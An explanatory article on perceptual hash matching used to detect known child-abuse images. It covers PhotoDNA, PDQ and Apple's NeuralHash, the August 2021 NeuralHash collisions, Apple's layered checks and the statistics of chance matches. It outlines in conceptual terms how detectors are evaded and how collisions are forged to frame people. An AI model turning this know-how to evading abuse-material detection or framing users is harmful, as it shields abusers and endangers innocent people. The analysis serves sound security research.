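# Attacks on perceptual hash matching and what they show about fixed detectors

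## How hash matching works and how it can fail

Perceptual hash matching recognises copies of images that someone has already identified as harmful. A child-protection organisation, a police force or a company computes a short fingerprint of each such image, called a hash, and puts it on a list. An online service then hashes every picture its users upload and checks whether the result is close to any hash on the list. The organisations exchange hashes rather than pictures, which matters when possessing the pictures is a crime. Services use the method against terrorist propaganda and intimate photographs shared without consent, but its best-known use is against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By 2021 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States, had a list of more than five million hashes, according to Ofcom's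 *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator.

Hash matching finds only images already on its list. A hash describes the layout of a whole picture, not the things in it. In Ofcom's example, two different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Finding new abuse images is a task for a learned classifier, a model trained to judge whether unseen content belongs to a harmful category.

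### Why an exact fingerprint is not enough

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256, is an older kind of fingerprint computed from the bytes of a file. Even the smallest change to those bytes produces an unrelated hash, a property cryptographers call the avalanche effect. This makes cryptographic hashes excellent for confirming that two files are identical but useless for detecting that they are similar. When a messaging app shrinks a photograph or saves it in another format, the bytes change and the hash no longer matches. Measuring the distance between hashes doesn't help, because the hashes of two almost identical pictures are as far apart as those of two unrelated pictures. As the blog Educated Guesswork points out in *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, someone could evade a list of cryptographic hashes by slightly recolouring one pixel, without knowing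 anything about how the hash works.

When software fails to recognise a copy of an image, an investigator has to look at it. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, put such repeat exposures in Australian law enforcement at hundreds of thousands a year. They tested a perceptual hash called PDQ on 225,887 images from ten real investigations. After they converted each image to a randomly chosen file format, 99.96% of the copies still matched their originals, and almost 95% produced exactly the same hash. MD5 would have recognised practically none of them. PDQ took roughly 0.08 seconds for most files, against 0.02 for MD5, which is a small drawback.

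### From picture to hash

A perceptual hash gets this tolerance by working from the picture as a viewer would see it and discarding most of its information. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, describes a sequence that most designs share. Software first normalises the image, shrinking it to a standard size and often dropping the colour. It then extracts features, numbers that describe the broad arrangement of light, dark and edges. Next it quantises those numbers, rounding them into a short string of bits or small integers so that slight differences disappear. The software compares the resulting hash with others using a distance measure. Four functions recur in the research on attacks.

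| Hash | Maker and date | Output | Origin of its steps | Status of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft and Dartmouth College, 2009 | 144 numbers (1,152 bits) | Hand-designed | Licensed under a confidentiality agreement |
| pHash | Open source; set out in Zauner's thesis, 2010 | 64 bits | Hand-designed | Public |
| PDQ | Facebook, released 2019 | 256 bits | Hand-designed | Public |
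| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | 96 bits | Learned | Outline published; researchers extracted the rest from devices |

PhotoDNA computes its hash from the edges in an image. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but Prokos, Fendley and colleagues summarise other people's reconstructions of it in *Squint Hard Enough*. The function shrinks the image, converts it to greyscale and divides it into 36 overlapping regions, so that a small crop at the border has little effect on the hash. For each region, it adds up the strength of the edges in four directions. The four sums from each region make up the 144 numbers.

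pHash works with waves. A calculation called the discrete cosine transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture, and pHash keeps only the broad ones because resizing and compression mostly disturb the fine ones. Each of its 64 bits records whether one wave is stronger or weaker than the average. Facebook, in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), credited pHash as the inspiration for PDQ but wrote the new function from scratch. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 block of waves and compares each with the median, which gives 256 bits, half of them ones in any picture with enough detail.

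Engineers chose every one of those steps, but in NeuralHash a neural network extracts the features. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how. The network, which has 1.8 million adjustable parameters, turns a resized image into 128 numbers. Apple trained it contrastively, pushing the outputs for two versions of one picture together and the outputs for different pictures apart. The 128 numbers define a point in a 128-dimensional space divided by 96 fixed planes, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the point is on. Apple said in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) that it wanted a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy to get the same hash as its original.

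### The matching rule

A hash function by itself decides nothing. The whole test, or matcher, consists of a hash function H, a list of known hashes, a way to measure distance, and a threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. For an uploaded image x and a listed image y, the two match when

distance(H(x), H(y)) ≤ threshold

Hashes made of bits are usually compared by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ on average in 128 of their 256 positions, and PDQ's designers recommend a matching threshold of about 30. PhotoDNA hashes consist of larger numbers instead of single bits, so a comparison has to add up the sizes of the differences. Microsoft has disclosed neither the formula nor the threshold it uses, so researchers use estimates of both. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* interprets Apple's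 NeuralHash system as requiring exact agreement, a threshold of zero, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as also allowing near matches.

A toy hash shows what the threshold does. It divides a grey picture into eight cells, in two rows of four, and measures the brightness of each from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It assigns 1 to each cell brighter than the average of all eight and 0 to the others. The average is 120 in each picture below.

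| Picture | Top row | Bottom row | Hash | Distance from listed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 200, 190, 118, 50 | 180, 122, 70, 30 | 1100 1100 | 0 |
| Shrunken copy | 199, 188, 121, 52 | 181, 117, 71, 31 | 1110 1000 | 2 |
| Stranger | 150, 140, 20, 160 | 170, 145, 15, 160 | 1101 1101 | 2 |

The copy is almost the same picture as the listed image. No cell has changed by more than five points, but two cells that were close to the average have crossed it, so two bits have flipped. The stranger is a different picture, with a dark stripe where the listed image has a dark half, but its hash also differs from the listed image's by two bits. A threshold of 2 therefore matches both pictures, and a threshold of 1 matches neither. No threshold can separate them, because the hash has discarded the information that distinguishes them.

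Eight bits are far too few. Of the 256 possible hashes, 37 lie within two bits of any given one, so a two-bit threshold would match about one unrelated picture in seven if all hashes were equally common. Longer hashes put much more distance between unrelated pictures, but any threshold loose enough to match pictures altered by ordinary handling still matches some unrelated pictures whose hashes happen to be similar.

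### Two accidents and two attacks

Even when no one is attacking it, a matcher can fail in two ways. It can miss a listed image that ordinary handling has altered too much (a false negative), or it can match two unmodified, visibly different images by chance (a false positive). Such a pair of images is called a natural collision.

Each of these failures can also be caused deliberately. Evasion means changing a listed image so that it looks the same to a person but no longer matches. It appeals to people who trade in the material or want to keep it in an account that a service scans.

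In a crafted collision, someone alters a harmless image until it matches a chosen hash. Cryptographers call this a second preimage, meaning a second input that produces the same output as an existing one. Prokos and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to frame a particular person by getting an innocent-looking picture into that person's account. They also describe one who wants to learn who is sharing a certain picture, and so circulates a version that triggers an alert whenever someone forwards it. A censor might instead alter an illegal image so that its hash is close to that of, say, a political campaign picture. If a curator adds the altered image to the list in good faith, everyone who shares the campaign picture triggers a match. Struppek and colleagues add the saboteur, who would flood the reviewers with false alarms.

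Evasion and forgery exploit opposite properties of a hash, as Educated Guesswork observes. Evasion is easy when small changes to an image change its hash, and forgery is easy when an attacker can move the hash gradually towards a target. A cryptographic hash offers almost no protection against evasion but strong protection against forgery. A perceptual hash gives up some resistance to forgery to gain some resistance to evasion. Its output changes gradually as the image changes, so a resized copy can keep the same hash, but a forger can also approach a target hash in small steps.

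Raising the match threshold makes evasion harder and forgery easier. If the threshold is T, an evader must move the hash more than T from its original value, while a forger who starts with an unrelated picture at distance D from the target must reduce that distance by at least D − T. With PDQ, unrelated pictures are typically about 128 bits apart, so at a threshold of 30 an evader must change at least 31 bits and a forger about 98. At a threshold of 60, the figures are 61 and 68. Bit counts are a crude measure of effort because some bits flip far more easily than others, but the effect has the same direction for any hash. A higher threshold also reduces accidental misses and increases accidental matches. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel raised the PhotoDNA threshold from 150 to 175 on a set of celebrity portraits, the share of near-identical pictures it missed fell from 24.1% to 17.8%, and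 natural collisions rose from 1 to 32.

### Deterministic, hand-designed, fixed

People who discuss these systems often run together three properties that have little to do with one another.

A function is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Every hash in the table is deterministic, including NeuralHash, whose network involves no randomness once it is trained. In practice, however, NeuralHash has so many rounding steps that differences in hardware arithmetic can make different phone models produce hashes a few bits apart for the same picture. In principle this is no real obstacle to an attacker, but it causes difficulty for a system that needs exact matches.

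Engineers designed the steps of PhotoDNA, PDQ and pHash by hand, while NeuralHash's parameters were learned through a training procedure. Training a hash this way doesn't make it a classifier. Apple (2021) stated in its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* that NeuralHash had never trained on abuse images and could not judge whether a new picture contained abuse. In the same document, Apple described a separate Messages feature that did use a classifier to warn children about sexually explicit photographs, without comparing the photographs with a list.

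A detector is fixed if its function and its list stay the same while an attacker works on it. Any of the four could be fixed or not, depending on how the operator runs it. For example, a company could retune a hand-designed hash every month or leave a neural network unchanged for years.

Operators have strong reasons not to change their hash function. A hash list works only with the function that made it, and Ofcom knew of no way to convert a list from one function to another. Changing the function therefore means hashing all the original images again, and many organisations don't hold the originals or may not legally keep them. PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who worked from leaked code, confirmed that their results hold for the version now in service. Hash lists do grow (NCMEC added 1.4 million hashes in 2021), but adding new entries doesn't change the ones an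 attacker has already studied.

Apple also had a respectable reason to keep the detector fixed between releases: it wanted outside researchers to be able to verify that nobody had quietly repurposed the scanner. It promised that the NeuralHash algorithm, the encrypted list and the number of matches that would trigger a review would all ship inside the signed operating system and never change separately. But a detector that the public can audit is also one that attackers can study between releases. NeuralHash was therefore learned, deterministic and fixed between releases. A new version appeared on Macs in early 2024, without explanation from Apple.

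### What the attacker can reach

An attack that takes minutes for someone with the source code may be out of reach for someone without it, so results mean little unless the reader knows what the attacker had access to. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For hash matching, four levels of access cover most cases.

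An attacker with the most access knows the hash function's design, so they can follow the calculation from pixels to hash and work backwards from the hash they want. This has been possible for PDQ since Facebook published it. It has been possible for PhotoDNA since March 2026, when *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs agree with PhotoDNA's on a large collection of test images.

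At the next level down, the attacker has a local copy of the hashing program but doesn't know how it works inside. They can test as many images as they like without anyone seeing. PhotoDNA was at this level from 2020, after someone extracted a working program from forensic software. Lacking a local copy hinders an attacker more than not knowing the design. An attacker who can only query a live service has to upload an image and may never learn whether it matched, because services that find CSAM report it without telling the user. The provider can also notice a run of odd uploads and close the account. At the lowest level, the attacker gets no feedback and can only alter an image and hope the change works.

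The list of hashes is a separate secret from the hash function. A forger needs at least one listed hash as a target, but an evader doesn't need the list because they can hash the image they already have. Secrecy only partly protects the list, because anyone with a listed image and a copy of the function can compute that image's hash. Curators also guard the list because a hash can reveal something about the original image, which shows a victim.

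### Counting the cost

Almost any detector will fail against an opponent with unlimited resources, so the useful measure is the effort and resources a successful attack requires. Certifiers of smartcards, such as the chips in bank cards, have had to quantify this for years. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) awards points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. It scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it, because an attack that took a specialist months to find may take a novice an afternoon once a script is online. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), the current European Union version, keeps the same factors.

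Most of this also applies to image matching. Knowledge means the level of access just described. Computing time is how long the attack takes on a given machine. Queries are the number of times the attacker has to run the function. They are easy to make with a local copy but much riskier against a live service, where each one leaves a trace. For this reason, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), a study of PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, presents an attack designed to need few queries.

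Unlike attacks on smartcards, attacks on image matching can visibly damage the picture. If an evader has to ruin an image to get it past the matcher, they no longer have the picture they wanted to share. A forger will struggle to get anyone to save an image that has the right hash but looks like a coloured smear. A success rate therefore means little unless we know how much distortion the experimenters allowed.

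An evader has to alter an image only once to get it past a fixed detector. Prokos and colleagues note that other people can then share the altered image without triggering a match until it is checked against a different list or by a different detector. The effort per copy falls towards zero as the copies spread. A forged image likewise keeps its hash when people share it.

### On the server or on the device

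Where the matching happens largely determines which of these obstacles an attacker faces. Traditionally, it happens on the provider's servers. The provider keeps the function and the list private, under contracts that restrict who may see them, so an attacker can at most see how the live service responds. Ofcom found that operators can often spot attacks on such a system and respond. Forgery faces a second obstacle because a reviewer checks alleged matches and can easily recognize a harmless picture. This review doesn't reduce the user's privacy, because the provider could already read the upload.

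With end-to-end encryption, a server can't hash the content of a message because only the sender and recipient can read it. The proposed remedy is client-side scanning, which runs at least the first stage of the matcher on the user's device before the content is encrypted or uploaded. In 2021, Apple planned to run NeuralHash on its customers' devices, which Struppek and colleagues call the first prominent case of this move from server to device.

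Prokos and colleagues distinguish several ways to build a hash matching system that runs at least partly on the user's device. The simplest puts both the hash function and the list of known hashes on the device. Another, which they call edge hashing, computes all or part of the hash on the device and sends the result to the provider. The provider keeps the list private but receives a fingerprint of every picture the user handles. The most elaborate uses cryptography to compare the hash with the list, so that the provider learns only about matches and the user learns nothing about the list. Apple planned to use this last design.

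Cryptography can hide the list and whether a match occurred from the user, but it cannot hide the hash function, because the user's device has to run it. An attacker who could otherwise only query a live service can extract the program from a device they own, copy it to a faster machine and test as many images as they like. On an encrypted system, a forged match also shows a human reviewer a private picture that the provider could not otherwise have opened, so the forgery breaches someone's confidentiality even when the reviewer clears them.

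## The NeuralHash collisions of August 2021

Outsiders made two different pictures produce the same NeuralHash less than two weeks after Apple's plan to run the hash function on its customers' devices became public. The hash function was only one part of a larger system, and nobody got to test the other parts.

### From announcement to collision

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*. The company would check photos that American customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known CSAM. It planned to release the feature later that year in an update to iOS 15, the iPhone's operating system. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that governments could use the scanner for other purposes. Apple responded on 13 August with a longer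 paper on the system's security, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

Customers' phones already contained a copy of the NeuralHash network. Someone using the apparent pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar found it hidden in iOS 14.3, an earlier release, and rebuilt the function in Python, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* dates Ygvar's public post to Wednesday 18 August, while a report from The Verge, quoted by OSNews, dates it a day earlier. The post explained how to extract the network from a current iPhone or Mac and convert it to a format that ordinary computers can run.

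These reports don't include how many hours Ygvar spent. Finding and rebuilding the function took real skill in reverse engineering, but only one person needed that skill. After 18 August anyone who could follow instructions could make a local copy. Smartcard certifiers score discovering an attack and repeating it separately, and the gap between the two is the firmest conclusion we can draw from this case. The function went unnoticed on phones while outsiders had no particular reason to look for it, and it stayed secret for 13 days after they had one.

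Within hours, Cory Cornelius produced the first crafted collision, an artificial image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Someone guessing blindly would need around 2⁹⁵ attempts, or 40 billion billion billion, to match a chosen 96-bit hash. An attacker who has the network can instead use standard optimisation software to move an image's hash gradually towards the target.

That first forgery was obviously synthetic, but the quality improved markedly within a day. The blog round-up *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that by 8 September, three weeks after the first forgery, a demonstration website was showing kitten pictures that a person might plausibly keep, all with the hash of one dog photograph.

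### Two pairs that nobody made

Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, wanted to know whether different pictures would also collide if nobody had altered them to do so. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), published on 19 August, Dwyer hashed the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train image classifiers. An efficient search for identical hashes took a few hours and required no expertise in attacks.

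Dwyer set aside 8,272 exact duplicates in ImageNet, which left 595 matches. Nearly all of these paired a picture with a resized, recompressed or watermarked version of itself, which NeuralHash is designed to match. Two were natural collisions, one between a nail and a ski and the other between a hatchet and a nematode worm.

This amounts to two failures in about 1 trillion comparisons. Dwyer gave the total as 2 trillion, which counts every pair twice. An ideal 96-bit hash would almost certainly have produced no failures, so NeuralHash spread pictures over far fewer values than 96 bits allow.

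Apple reported three false matches when it compared 100 million harmless photographs with hashes of NCMEC's collection. Dwyer thought the ImageNet result was plausibly consistent with Apple's, but the two are hard to compare, because Apple counted photographs, each checked against a whole list, and didn't give the list's length. At the ImageNet rate, 100 million photographs would produce three false matches against a list of about 15,000 hashes, and about 1,000 against a list of five million, roughly the size of NCMEC's at the time. If Apple used anything like the full list, it found far fewer false matches than the ImageNet rate would give. Dwyer suggested this might be because both natural pairs showed objects on plain backgrounds, which are unlikely to resemble the pictures on the list. The ImageNet rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only two collisions.

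### The checks behind the hash

NeuralHash was the first of five checks a photograph had to pass through before Apple would report anyone. The public collisions defeated this check, at least in the version then on phones.

Apple would blind (encrypt) the list of hashes so that nobody could read them from the device. To prevent any one government from adding pictures of its choice, Apple would include a hash only if child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. The phone would compare each photograph with the list using private set intersection, a technique that would keep the result unreadable on the device. It would then upload the photograph with a "safety voucher", an encrypted packet containing the result and a small copy of the photograph.

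The collisions did not break the blinding of Apple's hash list. Cornelius had chosen the target hash, but an attacker trying to frame an iCloud user would need a hash from the real list, and the attacker's own phone would never confirm that a hash was on it. Because the function was public, however, Educated Guesswork expected at least some of the listed hashes to leak.

Apple's servers could open the vouchers only after an account had passed a threshold of about 30 matching pictures. Threshold secret sharing enforced this. Each matching voucher carried one piece of a key, and too few pieces revealed nothing about the key. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches in an account still below the threshold.

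Apple set its threshold of 30 matches by assuming one false match per million photographs. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude over its measured rate, although the assumed rate was about 33 times higher. It also assumed a photo library larger than any that existed, and chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of five million photographs would contain five false matches on average, and the chance of it reaching 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

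That calculation assumes that false matches are independent. The researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, pointed out that people take bursts of nearly identical photographs, so one accidental match could be counted several times. A forger doesn't rely on chance, but would need to get more than 30 forged pictures into the victim's iCloud library to pass the threshold. The kitten website showed that making many forgeries for one hash was feasible, but nobody demonstrated getting them into a victim's library.

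Once an account had passed the threshold, a second perceptual hash on Apple's servers would compare the small copies with the known material. Apple chose this function to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash and kept it secret, so outsiders could test only a substitute. In Roboflow's *Apple's CSAM NeuralHash Collision*, Dwyer ran the first crafted pair through CLIP, an OpenAI network that links pictures to words. CLIP easily distinguished the two, associating the photograph with words about dogs and the forgery with words such as "generated".

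The result is encouraging but weak, because Cornelius had not tried to fool CLIP. An adaptive attacker would try to fool both functions, which is harder and is the subject of later research on added layers. Educated Guesswork raised a subtler concern, that two functions can look independent without being so. If the second function simply scrambled the output of the first, the two hashes of any picture would look completely different, yet every pair that collided under one would collide under the other. A second hash helps only to the extent that it fails on different pictures from the first, and Apple published no figures on the overlap.

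Finally, Apple employees would look at the small copies. Apple wasn't allowed to hold the original images, so they would judge whether a picture showed child abuse, not whether it matched a particular entry on the list. They would reject a picture of a kitten whatever its hash. The public collisions therefore did nothing to defeat human review, though a large number of forgeries that got past the second hash could have given the reviewers more pictures than they could check.

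The checks after the first are meant to catch false matches. They don't help against evasion, because a listed picture that no longer matches never reaches them. The threshold makes evasion easier, since a person with a large collection needs to alter only enough pictures to keep the number of matches below it. The Educated Guesswork post proposed only one countermeasure, keeping NeuralHash secret, and that secrecy ended on 18 August. But the post also noted that evasion had never been difficult, because Apple would scan only photographs being uploaded to iCloud, and anyone could turn uploads off.

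### "Not the final version"

Apple told Motherboard that the code online was a generic version of NeuralHash, different from the one it would use for iCloud. Apple also said it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret, since it had invited researchers to inspect it.

The second reply greatly weakens the first, because attackers could have extracted a final version that was open to inspection just as Ygvar extracted the early one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who later co-wrote *Squint Hard Enough*, told Motherboard that he expected collisions in whatever version Apple eventually activated. He acknowledged that Apple might change the function first, but considered the demonstration a valid proof of concept.

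Later evidence favours Green. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the network from an iPhone running firmware 16.2, two generations after the release in which Ygvar found it, and the 2021 conversion tool still worked. Using that copy, they found natural collisions between images of faces, and Apple told them it had reproduced all their results. The literal claim still cannot be tested, because Apple never released a version that it described as final.

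Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, suspected that Apple had also improvised the second hash. In *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2021), he observed that the original specification didn't mention it. Apple's announcement paper indeed describes a manual review but no second hash. But the security paper of 13 August, published five days before Ygvar's code became news, describes one. So Apple didn't invent the second hash in response to the collision, though it may have added it in response to the first week of criticism.

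On a call with reporters, Apple predicted that checking the second hash would reveal such a forgery as an error before any reviewer saw it, but nobody outside the company had examined that hash.

### How much the collision changed

Experts disagreed about what had happened, partly because they were judging different things. Green and Ryan Duff, director of cyber products at the security firm SIXGEN, were judging the hash function. Duff told Motherboard that NeuralHash looked "pretty susceptible to preimage attacks", meaning crafted collisions. He thought there was essentially no chance that someone's own photographs would match the list. The danger was that someone else might send them a picture that did.

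Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple had thought about the cryptography but never seemed to consider how adversaries would treat the rest of the system. This is too harsh as a description of Apple's documents, since the paper of 13 August discusses deliberately altered images, coerced reviewers and corrupted lists. It is fairer as a comment on evasion, because the layers after NeuralHash did nothing to stop it.

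Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, thought the collision changed little. In his view, anyone familiar with perceptual hashes already expected evasion and forgery to be possible once the function became known, and Apple had imperfect countermeasures against forgery. He was surprised only that a version of NeuralHash was already on people's devices. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, went further, telling Motherboard that a forger could only annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage until the company built a filter.

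Fears that people could be framed were sometimes exaggerated. Hector Martin, a developer quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, imagined police sending a suspect more than 30 forged pictures to give Apple access to the suspect's photographs, which the police could then subpoena. Under Apple's design, the servers could open only the vouchers that matched, so the police would have obtained only small copies of the pictures they had sent.

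According to Rescorla, Jonathan Mayer of Princeton had made several of the same points in the press about why the collision mattered less than it seemed. Yet Mayer firmly opposed Apple's plan. He and Anunay Kulshrestha had built a similar system, and they called the technology dangerous in a newspaper article, which Engadget covered in *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's*. They objected that an operator could swap in a different list and search for political material without users noticing. A perfect hash function would not prevent this, and would arguably make the censorship more accurate.

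Rescorla and Weaver had the better argument on the narrow question of whether the August collisions would have led Apple to report innocent people. A forger still lacked a confirmed target hash and a way to plant the pictures and get them past human review. Their argument depends, however, on a secret second hash and a review team that had never handled a real caseload. Green's claim depends on neither, because it concerns only the hash function, which anyone could test at home.

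### Withdrawal and a new version

Apple postponed the launch on 3 September 2021, saying it would gather input and make improvements. The Free Speech Project's *Release of proposed Apple surveillance software to fight child sexual abuse delayed* reports that on 15 October, 14 cybersecurity researchers published a 46-page study arguing that scanning on people's own devices was open to abuse and wasn't guaranteed to prevent crime.

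In December 2022, while announcing new security features for iCloud, Apple told Wired that it had dropped the tool. Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photo* quotes Apple's statement that it would invest instead in Communication Safety, the classifier that warns children about explicit pictures in Messages. Apple gave little explanation until the following year, when the child-safety group Heat Initiative pressed it to reconsider. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) summarises the reasons given by Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety. He said scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to bulk surveillance and demands for searches of other encrypted messaging systems. Collisions aren't among those reasons. They may have added to the pressure on Apple, but nothing on the public record shows that they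 ended the plan.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. A new version that uses lower-precision arithmetic reached Macs around the start of 2024, a year after Apple abandoned the scanner.

The two researchers ran the new model on the same 202,599 celebrity portraits they had used for the old one. In their main text they call the results very similar, but this is true only of unblurred faces, where each version produced 12 natural collisions. With light blurring, the old model produced 12 and the new one 50. With heavy blurring, the old model produced 270 and the new one more than 1,000. Nobody had reverse-engineered the new network at the time of their study, but they could run it with public software from the files on a Mac.

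## How often unrelated images match by chance

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 natural collisions among celebrity portraits. Whether that is a lot depends on how many an ideal hash of the same length would have produced. The rate of chance matches matters to the people a false match might expose. It also matters to attackers, because an operator can raise the threshold to make evasion harder only until unrelated pictures start to match too often.

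### The birthday bound

Imagine an ideal hash that gives every unrelated picture n random bits, as if by tossing a fair coin for each one. Two particular pictures then get the same hash with probability 1/2ⁿ. But a collection of N pictures contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is another chance of a collision. This is why a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday: 23 people form 253 pairs. The expected number of collisions is

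N(N − 1)/2 × 1/2ⁿ

The expected number of matching pairs among N pictures with n-bit hashes reaches one when N is about 1.4 × 2^(n/2). On average, the first collision comes slightly sooner, after about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) pictures. Cryptographers usually drop the constant and call 2^(n/2) the birthday bound. For a 96-bit hash such as NeuralHash, the bound is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion pictures. *On (Multi)-Collision Times* (2014) explains that the bound describes an attacker who knows nothing about the function and hashes one input after another. The bound also assumes a well-designed function.

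Doubling the size of a collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and so the number of collisions also roughly quadruples. A collision count from a small collection is therefore of little use for estimating collisions in a large one until it is converted to a rate per pair.

### The price of tolerance

Most matchers also accept hashes that differ in a few bits. Lamberger and Teufl (2012), in *Memoryless Near-Collisions, Revisited*, give the arithmetic for an ideal hash. The number of n-bit strings that differ from a given one in at most t positions is

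S = Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to t

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. Two unrelated hashes therefore match with probability S/2ⁿ, and the wait for the first match shrinks by a factor of √S.

For n = 96 and t = 17, S is about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ out of 7.9 × 10²⁸ possible hashes, so about one in 20 billion pairs of unrelated pictures matches. A collection of only 200,000 pictures contains 20 billion pairs, and on average the first match comes after about 178,000 pictures, between 2¹⁷ and 2¹⁸.

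| Bits allowed to differ, out of 96 | Exact-match hash with the same chance of a match | Average number of pictures before the first match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 bits | 350 trillion |
| 5 | 70 bits | 44 billion |
| 10 | 52 bits | 99 million |
| 17 | 34 bits | 178,000 |

Tolerating 17 differing bits, less than a fifth of the hash, removes almost two-thirds of its power to tell pictures apart. A longer hash can tolerate more differences and still tell pictures apart well. By the same formula, an ideal 256-bit hash with PDQ's recommended threshold of 30 would distinguish pictures as well as an exact match on 126 bits.

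### Biased and correlated bits

Real hashes fall short of this ideal because their bits are not fair coins. Suppose bit i equals 1 in a share pᵢ of all pictures. Two unrelated pictures agree on that bit if both have a 1 or both have a 0, which happens with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². If the bits are independent of one another, the chance that two whole hashes agree is the product over all n bits:

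P = Π (pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²)

A fair bit contributes a factor of 0.5 to the chance that two unrelated images match. A bit that equals 1 in 80% of pictures contributes 0.68, so two such bits lower that chance only slightly more than one fair bit does. Correlation between bits weakens the hash further, but this formula ignores it. If two bits always agree, one of them is redundant, yet the formula counts both.

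The total loss can be expressed as an equivalent number of independent bits. If two unrelated pictures match with probability P, for whatever reason, the matcher has the same rate of chance matches as an ideal exact-match hash of −log₂ P bits.

The number of independent bits a hash is equivalent to can be estimated from the spread of distances between unrelated pictures. With m fair, independent bits, the share of bits that differ between two pictures averages 0.5 and has a variance of 0.25/m. The more the bits duplicate one another, the wider the spread. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured this spread on about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photographs. Their figures imply that NeuralHash has about 69 equivalent bits out of 96, pHash 59 out of 64 and PDQ 243 out of 256. Blockhash, an older function that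 records the brightness of blocks in a picture, has only about 41 out of 256.

These estimates describe typical pairs, but collisions come from rare pairs that are unusually alike. If NeuralHash behaved like a 69-bit hash for all pairs, the first collision would be expected after about 30 billion pictures. Roboflow found two collisions among 1.43 million ImageNet pictures, which is the rate expected from a hash of about 39 bits.

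### What happens with faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (USENIX Security 2026) suspected that faces would be harder to tell apart than other subjects. They chose faces because they are common in both abuse images and the photos on people's phones. They compared portraits from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, with pictures from PASS, which contains no people. They also blurred the portraits to several degrees, because abusers may blur faces to hide identities.

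They first hashed 30,000 pictures of each kind and measured how often each NeuralHash bit equalled 1. On the pictures without people, every bit equalled 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. On portraits, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred portraits, 61 did. That range is generous, since over 30,000 pictures a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 would almost always equal 1 between 49% and 51% of the time.

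Given these biases, the product formula predicts the first collision at about 245 trillion pictures without people, 12 trillion portraits, or 18 billion heavily blurred portraits. The figure for pictures without people is close to ideal.

The two researchers then hashed 202,599 pictures of each kind and looked for identical hashes. They checked the matching pictures by eye and counted unclear cases as correct matches. The first collision between different portraits came after about 70,000 pictures (2^16.1) rather than 12 trillion. The 12 collisions involved 24 pictures. Among the heavily blurred portraits, five different pictures shared one hash in two cases.

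Twelve collisions in about 20 billion pairs correspond to roughly 31 equivalent bits. Bias alone would have reduced the 96 bits to about 87, so the other 56 must have been lost because the bits depend on one another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested for dependence directly, by counting how often each pair of bits agreed. Independent fair bits agree half the time. On portraits, 14% of bit pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people. This test can't fully separate dependence from bias, since two independent bits that each equal 1 in 80% of pictures will agree 68% of the time. The gap between 12 trillion and 70,000 is much better evidence of dependence.

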